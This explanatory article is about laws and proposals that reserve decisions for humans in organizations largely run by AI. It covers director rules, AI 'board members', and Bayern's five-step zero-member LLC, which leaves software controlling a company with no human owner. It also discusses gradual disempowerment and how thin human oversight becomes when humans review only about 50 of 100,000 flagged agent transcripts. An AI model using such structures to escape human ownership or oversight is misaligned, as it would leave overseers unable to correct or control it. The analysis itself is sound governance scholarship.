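# Reserving Decisions for Humans in Organizations Staffed by AI

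## What does it mean to reserve authority for humans in an organization staffed by AI?

An AI-staffed organization is a company, public agency or military unit in which AI systems do most of the work, including managers' work such as setting priorities, assigning tasks and checking results. Reserving authority for humans means making a rule, usually a law, that keeps certain posts, acts or decisions with human beings however capable the AI systems become. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed such rules for companies, agencies and armed forces. The idea has precedents in company law, which leaves some matters to a shareholder vote, and in professional licensing law, which allows only licensed people to do certain work.

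People can have the right to decide without controlling what happens. A minister who signs two hundred papers in an afternoon has the right to refuse any of them, but whoever drafted them has most of the control. Similarly, an AI-staffed organization could obey every rule on human authority while the AI staff held most of the control.

### How far the handover had gone by late 2026

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own), and where its computing power goes. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*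 (Huamani, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in July, up from under 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the degree of automation. An AI system therefore estimated how much of the work AI systems do, which is a small case of delegated management and a reason to treat the 26% with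 caution.

The share is higher for code. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code base in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), in which the Chinese financial site 金融界 cites the company's amended filing with the US securities regulator. According to the filing, the code that each engineer contributed per day in the third quarter was also more than 45 times the 2024 average. That multiple calls for caution, because the company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that an earlier eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, as lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

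The work people still do matters more here than the totals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Many managers would recognize this division of labor and be comfortable with it. Anthropic is an unusual firm, since it builds the tool and has strong reasons to use it heavily, and by its own figures it does not yet fit the definition of an AI-staffed organization. But one measure at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

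### Why each step can make sense and the result can still be bad

An AI system in a firm's purchasing department might start by drafting orders, with a manager approving nearly all of them. After a year, the manager lets it place small orders alone. The size limit then rises because the orders have been good and approvals slow everyone down. The buyer who knew the suppliers retires, and the firm sees no point in training another. A new manager now has the right to approve large orders but no way to tell good ones from bad. Everyone has acted sensibly, but if the same thing happens in finance, hiring and planning, nobody directs the firm.

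*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems have always needed people. Labor has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse an order. If AI replaces people, these systems no longer need them. People's deliberate influence also weakens, because they have less money and leverage.

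Humans can lose authority over decisions even if no AI system disobeys them. Kulveit and colleagues point to ordinary incentives that could cause this. A firm that keeps strict human oversight is at a disadvantage against a rival that does not. AI labor is easy to copy, while a human expert takes years to train. Employment law and payroll taxes add to the burden of employing people but hardly apply to AI. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes that outcome more likely. Politicians might still pass laws, but ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to word them and what existing law says.

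People disagree about how likely such scenarios are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of them, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. The purchasing example requires only a system good enough that checking it seems a waste of time.

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible remedies into four groups. The first is measurement, which could track, for example, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. RAND has also worked on measures of human agency. The second group limits AI influence through laws, taxes and cultural norms. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI autonomy in some fields, or restrict AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue could pay for human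 participation. The third group strengthens human influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools. The fourth is research into what they call system-wide alignment, or how to keep a whole society of interacting people and AI systems working for human ends.

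Reserving authority for humans is one way to limit AI influence. The paper has low expectations for such limits, which it calls "stopgaps". The more value a limit gives up, the stronger the motive to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind countries that do not. Still, the paper suggests that stopgaps could buy time for something more durable.

In a simulation in Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, human institutions lose the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years with no remedies, and after 25 to 35 years with procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention to high-impact problems. Sahoo chose the equations that produce these figures, so they illustrate the delay rather than measure it. More usefully, he gives a reason to reserve some high-impact decisions for people who may be worse at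 making them, which is that people lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it. On that view, the firm should have kept a buyer who knew the suppliers, even if that meant some worse orders.

### Four forms of proposal

The proposals differ in what they reserve for humans. A reserved office is a post, such as director, officer or commander, that only a human may hold. Bills in the United States that would bar AI from company office take this approach. Such a rule determines who holds the top posts but need not affect how work is done or decisions are made below them.

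Reserved acts are kinds of work that only a qualified human may perform or sign for. In many places only a licensed engineer may certify the design of a bridge, so even if an AI system produced every drawing, an engineer would still have to sign the design. The rule applies to the work, regardless of which firm does it or who runs that firm.

When a decision is reserved for humans, AI systems may do all the preparation, but the result takes effect only when a human approves it. A merger is a good model because managers and their advisers negotiate for months before the shareholders vote. A similar rule for an AI-staffed company might let its systems find the target, value it and write the contract, but leave a human to take the step that binds the company.

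Licensing applies to the whole firm. A company run mainly by AI would have to register with the state, or get its permission to operate, and meet conditions in return. Bills in Argentina deal with such companies. The conditions could include reserving offices or decisions for humans, so a license is partly a way to impose the other three forms and to let officials find out who is using AI to do what.

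### Formal and real authority

All four forms grant what economists call formal authority, the right to decide. Whether they also grant real authority, effective control over what is decided, depends mostly on who knows what. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a small mathematical model of the difference. The model was meant for human managers, but it fits this problem well.

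A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike at the start. One would give the superior her highest profit, B. One would give the subordinate his highest private benefit, b, which might be an easier job or a better career. The same project can be best for both. At least one project is so bad that neither would choose without knowing more. Each tries to find out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

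If the superior learns the payoffs, she picks her own favorite and the subordinate's opinion makes no difference. If she does not and he does, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, since on average his proposal does her some good and a blind choice might do harm. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides in effect with probability

(1 − E)e.

Suppose the subordinate is well informed, with e = 0.9, and let only the superior's knowledge vary.

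| | E = 0.6 | E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The superior decides | 60% | 5% |
| The subordinate decides | 36% | 85.5% |
| No project goes ahead | 4% | 9.5% |

The superior has the same formal authority in both columns, since nothing happens without the superior's consent. But at E = 0.05, the subordinate determines the outcome about 86% of the time.

How much the superior loses when E falls depends on how closely her interests match the subordinate's. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of her best profit, B, that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite project. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she expects EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.95, a fall in E from 0.6 to 0.05 reduces her expected profit from about 94% of B to about 86%, which a busy person might gladly accept. If α is 0.5, the same fall reduces it from 78% to about 48%. When the human in charge is uninformed, the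 outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI system's goals match the human's.

The superior chooses E by deciding how hard to look. In the model, she looks harder until the extra effort is no longer worth the extra benefit to her, which is (1 − αe)B per unit of E. With e = 0.9, that benefit is 0.55B when α is 0.5 but only 0.145B when α is 0.95, so she checks a subordinate's work less when the subordinate is well informed and seems trustworthy. This is harmless in the model because the model assumes she knows α. A person who manages AI systems has to estimate α, largely from work they now check less.

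Overload also lowers E. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a superior with many subordinates, whose cost of effort depends on the total attention she gives them. If she learns enough to judge 60% of the time with one subordinate, spreading the same attention over twelve reduces that to 5% for each, as the table's two columns show. Urgency lowers E too. The sooner a project loses its value, the shorter her investigation, and if α is high enough she approves without investigating.

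Twelve is a small number next to 30,000 agents. IT之家 reported that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity for further checks each week, and that about 50 of those go to human reviewers. The reviewers look for misconduct and do not approve projects, so the ratio can't be used to estimate E. But it shows roughly how little of such an organization's activity a person can read, and how much depends on the software that picks the 50.

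In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe one way an uninformed superior keeps some power. Their result that she always approves assumes that even a proposal she would not have chosen is no worse for her than doing nothing. If some of the projects the subordinate might propose would do her real harm, and he can prove which ones would not, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled out the harmful ones. She then gets information from him that she could not have found herself. For reserved decisions, this suggests that a human approver with little knowledge can still accomplish something if "no" is a workable answer and the evidence is of a kind she can check.

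The model is a simplification. People usually understand a proposal only in part, and it is unclear what an AI system's private benefit would be, or whether close supervision would reduce its initiative as it does the human subordinate's in the model. These doubts do not affect the part about information, which also gives a test for every proposal to reserve authority, namely whether the rule raises E or only adds a signature. A rule can raise E by giving each approver fewer decisions, more time, better training or a source of information other than the system that made the proposal. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an outsider might look for the effect by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with an allowance for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. A law that put one human director over thousands of agents and changed nothing else would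 leave that director somewhere near the right-hand column of the table.

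## May an AI be a company director or officer?

An AI system cannot lawfully be a company director in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany or Australia. Long-standing rules in these countries require directors to be natural persons (human beings) or at least legal persons, such as companies, and software is neither. The rules for officers, such as a chief executive or a treasurer, are often looser. A company can also hand over much of its management to an AI system without giving it a title.

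### Who may be a director

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law matters most in the United States. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company of any size can meet this rule with one human director. The same law lets a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, transfer board powers to another "person or persons", without the word "natural". Lawyers usually count a company as a person, so the powers could perhaps go to another company, but they could not go directly to an AI system.

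In Australia, only an individual aged 18 or over may become a director, according to the text of the rule on AustLII, a free legal database. *Who can be a director*, guidance from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, adds that a company may not be one.

German law is slightly stricter. Under the Stock Corporation Act (juris translation), only a natural person with unrestricted legal capacity may sit on the management board. The law on private limited companies sets the same condition in *§ 6 Directors*. The management board runs the company day to day, so the rule covers jobs that an American company would give to its chief executive and other officers.

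British law is looser than commentators often suppose. Before 2006, it did not restrict companies from appointing other companies as directors, according to a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2017). Section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) then required every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Any legal person may fill the other seats, according to the official note on that section. In the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* (2015), Parliament voted for a stricter rule to replace this one. Every director would have to be a natural person unless a minister made an exception. An appointment that broke the rule would be void, and the company would commit an offence by making it.

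The stricter rule is still not in force, although Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* cites it as though it applied. The section containing the rule came into force on March 4, 2024, but only "for specified purposes". According to the explanatory note to the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* (2024), the purpose was to let the minister write the exceptions. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* transition plan, which Companies House, the company registry, updated in August 2026, says that a company could still be a director once the rule took effect, but only if it were a UK entity whose own directors were all human and had verified their identities. The plan gives no date for this, and *Companies House reform* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, still described the timing as unclear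 in September.

Whether the law requires one human director or all human directors could matter a good deal. Suppose a British company has three directors, one human and two companies. Boards usually decide by majority, so the two companies could outvote the human every time. If each of them simply did what an AI system recommended, the firm would still comply with section 155, which requires only one human director.

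The penalty for having no human director is mild. The minister may order the company to appoint one and set a deadline of one to three months. Ignoring the order is an offence, for which the company and its officers can be fined.

### Officers are a different matter

Delaware law requires directors to be human but does not explicitly require this of officers. A company must have the officers specified by its bylaws or board, and enough of them to sign certain documents. One officer must keep the minutes. The law does imply that an officer is a "person", since it allows the same person to hold several offices, but the legal term "person" also includes companies.

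Nevada law has no such ambiguity. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Officers of corporation* (2020), every corporation must have a president, a secretary and a treasurer, or their equivalents, and all officers must be natural persons. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Board of directors* (2013) sets the same condition for directors, who must also be at least 18. But one person may hold two or more offices, so the law does not require a corporation to have many people in charge.

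California's law is harder to interpret. In a note on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, a lawyer concludes that a "President AI" is perhaps possible there. The lawyer points out that Section 312 of the state's Corporations Code lists the officers a corporation must have but does not expressly require them to be natural persons. Under Section 18, "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person, and Californian courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition, so Section 18's list may not be complete. The conclusion seems a stretch. Courts can widen a definition to cover things of a similar kind, but a computer program resembles a corporation much less than a partnership does. A corporation serving as an officer seems much more plausible, and that corporation could use any software.

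| | Directors | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | All natural persons; one is enough | No natural-person rule |
| Nevada | All natural persons, aged 18 or over | All natural persons |
| California | All natural persons | Text leaves doubt |
| United Kingdom | At least one natural person | Section 155 covers directors only |
| Germany | Management board: all natural persons with full legal capacity | The management board does the executive work |
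| Australia | All individuals, aged 18 or over | Section 201B covers directors only |

The gap for officers matters less than it may seem. A board that wants an AI system to run purchasing can give it access to the accounts and permission to place orders, and those orders will bind the company much as orders made through its website do. Giving the system the title of chief purchasing officer would add little. In Nevada, the company would have to give that title to a human or leave the post out, but it could still use the software to place orders.

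### What the AI "board members" were

Several organizations have nonetheless announced that an AI system had joined the board. The first to attract much attention was Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund, which in 2014 gave a place to Vital, a program that analyzed biotech investments. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) reports that Vital received voting rights on investment decisions. Hong Kong company law has no category of director that a program could fit, so Vital was not legally a director, but it had a place in the fund's own procedure. According to Bar and Bench, the managing partner said that the fund would not invest without Vital's approval.

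Such a sign-off is a veto, and it deserves more attention than the title. The human partners still had all the formal authority and could have dropped their promise at any time. But as long as they kept the promise, a program that held no office could block any investment they wanted to make.

In early 2024, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company gave Aiden Insight a more modest role, as a non-voting observer to analyze data, assess risks and help with planning. An observer is not a director, so the appointment did not conflict with any rule on who may be one. Lloyds Banking Group has a pilot program that uses AI in its board's work, and the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales has a virtual adviser called Alice Ing.

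In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave its board an AI system called SKAI, which Bana and Julka describe as an independent member with voting rights. The country's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons. Unless a special provision exempts the fund, SKAI's vote can have no more legal force than Vital's had, and the board's decisions depend on the human votes. The case is still worth following because the state owns the fund and could change the law for it.

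In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon named Tang Yu, a "virtual humanoid", the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, but did not give it a board seat. Chinese company law bars anyone without full legal capacity from being a director or senior manager, and software has no legal capacity. The title was probably a label for a set of management tools, and it also brought good publicity. People at the subsidiary still had to sign whatever the law required a manager to sign.

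### A company with no members

In a 2014 article on what he called the zero-member LLC, the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a way to put software in charge of a company without appointing it to any position. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common form of American business whose owners are called members. An LLC needs no board of directors, so the natural-person rule for directors does not apply. Most of its internal rules come from a contract called the operating agreement, which the members can write more or less as they please.

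The method has five steps:

1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. This person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software to the company, with enough money to keep it running.
4. The founder resigns as a member.
5. Nobody takes the founder's place, and the company carries on.

Most of this argument is ordinary. It relies largely on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that a number of states have adopted. Under the act, the operating agreement binds both the company and its members, and a member has the power to leave. The last step is difficult because the act also provides that a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern answers that this rule is only a default. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may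 not change, and the 90-day rule is not among them, so an agreement could let the company continue indefinitely without members.

If he is right, the company remains a legal person that can own property, make contracts and sue, while software determines what it does. The software has no rights of its own and does not need any. It would need a way to handle money, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) cites another of Bayern's points, that a bank could let anyone or anything with the passcode make payments from an account.

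A period of 90 days looks like time to find a new member, for instance after the only owner dies, so a court might conclude that the legislature never meant to let a company exist permanently without owners. A court might also doubt that an operating agreement can survive the departure of everyone who agreed to it. Bayern can reply that the company is still bound, but the only party left to enforce the agreement would then be a company that acts through the software. State laws also differ. Delaware's LLC statute requires a company with no members to wind up unless someone joins within a set period. No court seems to have ruled on the question, and a legislature could prohibit permanently ownerless companies with a one-sentence amendment.

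A company must also file reports, pay fees and taxes, and satisfy a bank's identity checks. Software can do much of the paperwork, or hire someone to do it, but a state can dissolve a company that falls behind, and no member would be there to fix the problem.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay see such companies as useful. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* summarizes their 2023 article in *Science*, where they argue that the law already allows zero-member LLCs. They would rather put AI agents inside legal entities that have to obey human law, because people could then track what the agents do and prevent harm. Fagan is more concerned about businesses that nobody owns. He describes an automated newsletter whose ownership records disappear. It could keep finding articles, sending emails and collecting payments, and it could undercut its competitors because no owner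 would pay tax on the profits. He proposes treating untraceable software like abandoned property and giving it to the first person who gains access and takes custody. If capturing the software cost more than it was worth, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

For most purposes, a founder doesn't need to take Bayern's fifth step. A founder who stays on as the only member and never interferes gets nearly the same result with almost no legal risk. The founder could still step in at any time, but would first have to notice that something was wrong. A few statutes for blockchain-run companies, and bills in Argentina, deal with largely automated firms more explicitly.

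### The American bills and the four state laws

Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho enacted the first ban in 2022, through a bill that dealt mainly with animals and the environment and mentioned AI only briefly. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since joined them. These laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognizing an AI system as a person in future cases. AI Frontiers also points out that the laws leave open whether agents without legal personhood may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person.

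Two newer bills address company office directly. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett, would bar AI systems from being appointed or serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859*, from Senator Mike Moon, has nearly identical wording. Both bills also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying or owning property. Claggett, who has told reporters that a donkey would not become human by learning to speak, is motivated by the religious belief that only humans are made in God's image.

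Neither bill was among the enacted laws that AI Frontiers listed in September 2026. Missouri's legislative session had ended in May, so supporters there would have to introduce a new bill. Ohio's House Bill 469 will lapse if it has not passed by the end of December 2026, when the state's two-year legislative term ends.

The clause would change almost nothing for directors, since software could not hold that post anyway, but it would settle the kind of doubt about officers that exists in California. The word "manager" is ambiguous. In an LLC, a manager holds a formal position under the operating agreement, and a court could easily declare such an appointment void. In everyday speech, a manager is anyone who assigns work and checks the results. If "serve as" a manager had that wider meaning, Ohio would be banning much of what AI systems do in an AI-staffed organization. The narrower reading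 seems more likely, because the clause's only consequence is that the appointment has no legal effect, which would not matter for software that was never appointed.

Bayern's company would be a harder case under the Ohio bill. Its operating agreement does not name the software as a manager, but a judge could well decide that telling the company what to do is a "similar role". The ban on AI owning property would be easier to avoid, because the company would own everything, including the software.

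A more ordinary firm might have one human director who reads a summary each morning and approves whatever an AI system recommends. Because the director is human and the AI system holds no office, the firm complies with the law of Delaware and Nevada, with the four personhood laws as AI Frontiers reports them, and with the office-holding clauses in Ohio and Missouri. Human controllers have long held much the same position as this AI system by using nominee directors, who act on someone else's instructions.

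Other parts of the two bills might affect this firm more. Both bills would require the owner of an AI system to maintain proper oversight and control if its outputs could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety. An "owner" includes a company that deploys or operates the system. Failing to maintain oversight could count as negligence, so the firm could have to pay for harm that better supervision would have prevented. Missouri's bill would also void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system. The prospect of damages might persuade the firm to give its director more time or some independent advice, which the ban on AI directors would give it no reason to do.

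The bills differ over who else might have to pay. Missouri's would let courts hold a parent company or other controlling party responsible in some cases, such as when someone deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to cover the damage. Ohio's lists very similar cases, but as conditions that a claimant must prove before a parent company is liable.

Under Indian law, liability can extend to any person whose advice or instructions a board is accustomed to follow, according to Bar and Bench. An AI system is not a person, so the responsibility would fall on whoever configured or deployed it, or was accustomed to defer to it. Unlike a ban on appointing AI directors, this rule covers boards that follow an AI without appointing it, though a court would first have to identify the person responsible.

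### Should the law admit AI directors?

Some legal writers think the natural-person rule is out of date. In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that American corporations should have the option of AI directors, alongside humans and organizations, because AI directors could do some things that human directors cannot, the usual justifications for the rule fail, and the change would fit American ideals of business and freedom of contract. The amendment to the law would be simple. In *Codifying Command*, Kelley (2026) also wants AI systems to join human directors and have full power to decide. Until the law changes, Kelley suggests workarounds such as a power of attorney, a company that serves as a "wrapper" for the AI system, or bylaws that delegate decisions to it.

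The Oxford post makes a related case for letting firms serve as directors. Its author and Todd Henderson have proposed "board service providers", companies that would sell board services, preferably by serving as the whole board. Anyone who accepts this has given up the idea that a director must be a particular human being. The proposal would also make it easy to bring AI into a board's work, since a provider could use AI systems for nearly everything it does.

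One reply is that a company can get the benefits of an AI director without giving the AI a vote. Bana and Julka point out that a board depends on the executives it oversees for most of what it knows. An AI system that reads company records and outside data for the directors could reduce that dependence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it would raise the chance that the superior is informed, and it could do this as an adviser. In an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, researchers found that AI helped executives by making them consider alternatives and slow down, but only when the executives engaged with it critically. This supports having AI advise the board at meetings, but it is a rather weak argument for letting AI vote.

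An article in Bar and Bench raises a deeper objection, that a director's duties make sense only for someone with a mind. Indian law requires directors to act in good faith and use independent judgment, and they can be imprisoned for fraud. A program cannot be honest or dishonest in the legal sense, and nobody can imprison it. Making it a director would therefore leave no responsible person in that role. The article proposes instead to recognize AI systems as non-voting observers, each with a named human director accountable for its mandate.

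AI Frontiers disputes part of this, arguing that companies have no minds either, yet they own property and respond to fines. An AI agent with goals of its own would need money or computing power to pursue them, so a court could influence it by taking those away. If an agent caused harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, it might be hard to find a human at fault, but an agent with its own assets could at least pay. The article concedes that the comparison with companies has a weakness, because fines work on a company through managers and shareholders who fear losing their money or going to prison. It is unknown whether legal penalties would have any such effect on an AI system.

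The article argues that legislators should keep the option of AI personhood open, because bans are difficult to undo and the research is at an early stage, but it does not recommend personhood for today's language models. It warns that companies might use AI persons to escape their own liability, AI systems might use property and contracts to gain power at people's expense, and one firm could make an enormous number of copies. It recommends addressing these dangers with laws narrower than a ban on personhood, such as a ban on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts.

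The argument for keeping options open also applies to granting AI systems legal status. A legislature can repeal a ban by an ordinary vote, but withdrawing legal status from AI systems that already own property and have signed contracts would be much messier, because people would have lent them money and bought things from them. Daeenabi's proposal is, in principle, easier to reverse than full personhood. Shareholders in a Delaware company can usually remove a director without giving a reason, and they could presumably remove an AI director the same way. However, the shareholders would have to be willing to do so, and in a company with no members, nobody would have the right.

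## Which decisions must a board make itself, and may it rely on an AI's report?

An all-human board can still delegate most decisions to other people, or to software those people run. But company law reserves a few decisions for the directors themselves, and it requires them to take some care in making those decisions and in overseeing the rest of the business. Nearly all the relevant statutes and cases predate modern AI, so how they apply to AI-written work is partly guesswork.

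### What a board may hand over

The Delaware Code requires a corporation to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let directors leave nearly all the work to officers and employees. The board may also give its powers to a committee of one or more directors. But no committee may change the bylaws, or approve or recommend anything on which the statute requires a shareholder vote, apart from the election or removal of directors. Shareholders must vote on most mergers, changes to the certificate of incorporation, dissolution, and the sale of substantially all the company's assets.

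These are reserved decisions, so a merger cannot go ahead until the board votes for it. The vote has few formal requirements. A majority of directors normally makes a quorum, and the bylaws may lower this to a third. On a board of nine, three directors could then meet and two of them could approve a merger. If all nine agree, Delaware lets them consent by email instead of meeting. A director can also give consent that takes effect when a chosen event occurs, up to 60 days later.

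Under section 173 of the British Companies Act, each director "must exercise independent judgment". Directors may take advice, but they may not just do as someone else tells them. In *Madoff Securities v Raven*, an English judge said that a director breaches the duty by letting a dominant colleague "bamboozle" him into giving up his responsibilities altogether. In the lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the chief justice of New South Wales, remarks that AI, with its apparent self-confidence, can bamboozle directors too. Section 173 does allow directors to act in a way that the company's constitution authorizes. It is unclear whether a court would accept a constitution that required directors to follow an AI system, since almost nothing would be left of the duty.

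Section 76 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to lead the company on its own responsibility. German lawyers generally take this to mean that the board must itself decide the company's strategy, basic organization and top appointments, although others may prepare these decisions and carry them out. The rule is stricter than Delaware's because it covers a continuing task rather than a short list of transactions. It is also harder to enforce, because it is easy to check whether a board voted on a merger, but a board that adopts an AI system's strategy unchanged every year looks much like one that leads the company itself.

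Australian directors may delegate their powers to an employee or "any other person". Bell points out that this does not include an AI system. But the employee may use one. Directors are responsible for what a delegate does unless they had reasonable grounds to think the delegate was reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether a lawful delegation becomes unlawful if the employee passes the whole task to an AI system.

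### Which reports directors may rely on

Directors cannot check everything, so section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports from "any other person" whom the company chose with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert on the matter. An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and it is almost certainly not a person. California has a similar list of sources, according to the legal commentary site JD Supra. An article on Mondaq, a similar site, concludes that directors must rely on the humans who use and validate the AI.

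That is easy to arrange, because the statute covers reports that an officer *presents*, whoever or whatever wrote them. A finance chief can therefore bring an AI-written report to the board. A valuation firm that sells AI-written reports might also qualify, since companies are legal persons. The protection for company records does not mention an author. A court would be unlikely to treat a forecast as a record just because it was filed with the company's records, but sales ledgers, stock counts and incident logs are records even if software keeps them. In an AI-staffed organization, AI systems would write nearly all of these.

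The requirement of good faith limits how far directors may rely on a report. Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that reliance must be systematic and informed, and that Delaware does not protect blind reliance. The Australian statute goes further and requires directors to make "an independent assessment" of the advice. Bell doubts that they can do this when nobody knows what data or reasoning lies behind an AI system's answer. This objection is strong for a bare score or a yes-or-no recommendation, but weaker for a written valuation, because anyone can check the assumptions and arithmetic it sets out.

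### How informed directors must be

Most legal systems protect directors who make honest mistakes. In the United States the protection is called the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes the presumption, a court will not judge whether the decision was good.

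The best-known case in which shareholders did overcome it is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it for $55 a share, or about $690 million. He had picked the price based on what a buyer could afford to borrow, not on what the company was worth. He then called a board meeting for the next day without telling most directors what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study. The finance chief said that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, but that his work was not a valuation. After about two hours the board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

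The five outside directors were four chief executives and a former business school dean, and all of the directors knew the company well. The court still held that they had not made an informed business judgment and were liable to the shareholders. It also refused to count Van Gorkom's talk as a report they could rely on, because he did not know the main terms of the document he was describing. The same reasoning would apply to an officer who presents an AI-written report without understanding it.

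In 1986, Delaware's legislature softened the result by letting companies adopt exculpation clauses, which stop shareholders from recovering damages from directors for mere carelessness. Most large companies have one. To overcome the clause, a shareholder must allege specific facts that suggest bad faith, as the court explained in a recent case that the National Law Review describes.

Australian directors have less room to rely on others. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the securities regulator, ASIC, sued the directors of Centro, a shopping-center group whose 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year, and left out guarantees worth US$1.75 billion. The directors had relied on their finance staff and outside auditors, all of whom missed the errors. Justice Middleton held that this was no defense, because the directors knew about the debts and a careful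 reading by someone with basic accounting knowledge would have shown that the figures were wrong. He accepted that directors may have others prepare the accounts, but they must understand what they approve and apply "an enquiring mind" to it. On that reasoning, an AI system may prepare the accounts, but directors would still have to read them, even if the system had never made an accounting error. The court imposed no fine or ban on the non-executive directors, however.

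### The duty to monitor

Most corporate disasters come from things the board never voted on. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. But it added that only a "sustained or systematic" failure of oversight would make them liable, and for the next two decades such claims nearly always failed.

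*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) illustrates such a failure. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, which made only food, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings that never reached the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It rejected the argument that the managers' dealings with food inspectors were enough, because the board needed its own system for monitoring food safety.

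A board that has such a system is usually safe from liability, even if the system works badly. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew out of one of its planes in 2024. The shareholders listed "dozens of alleged red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). But the board had created a safety committee after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the court held that its response to the risks was a matter of business judgment. Some claims do survive, such as the one described in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, against two officers who allegedly kept known regulatory problems from the board.

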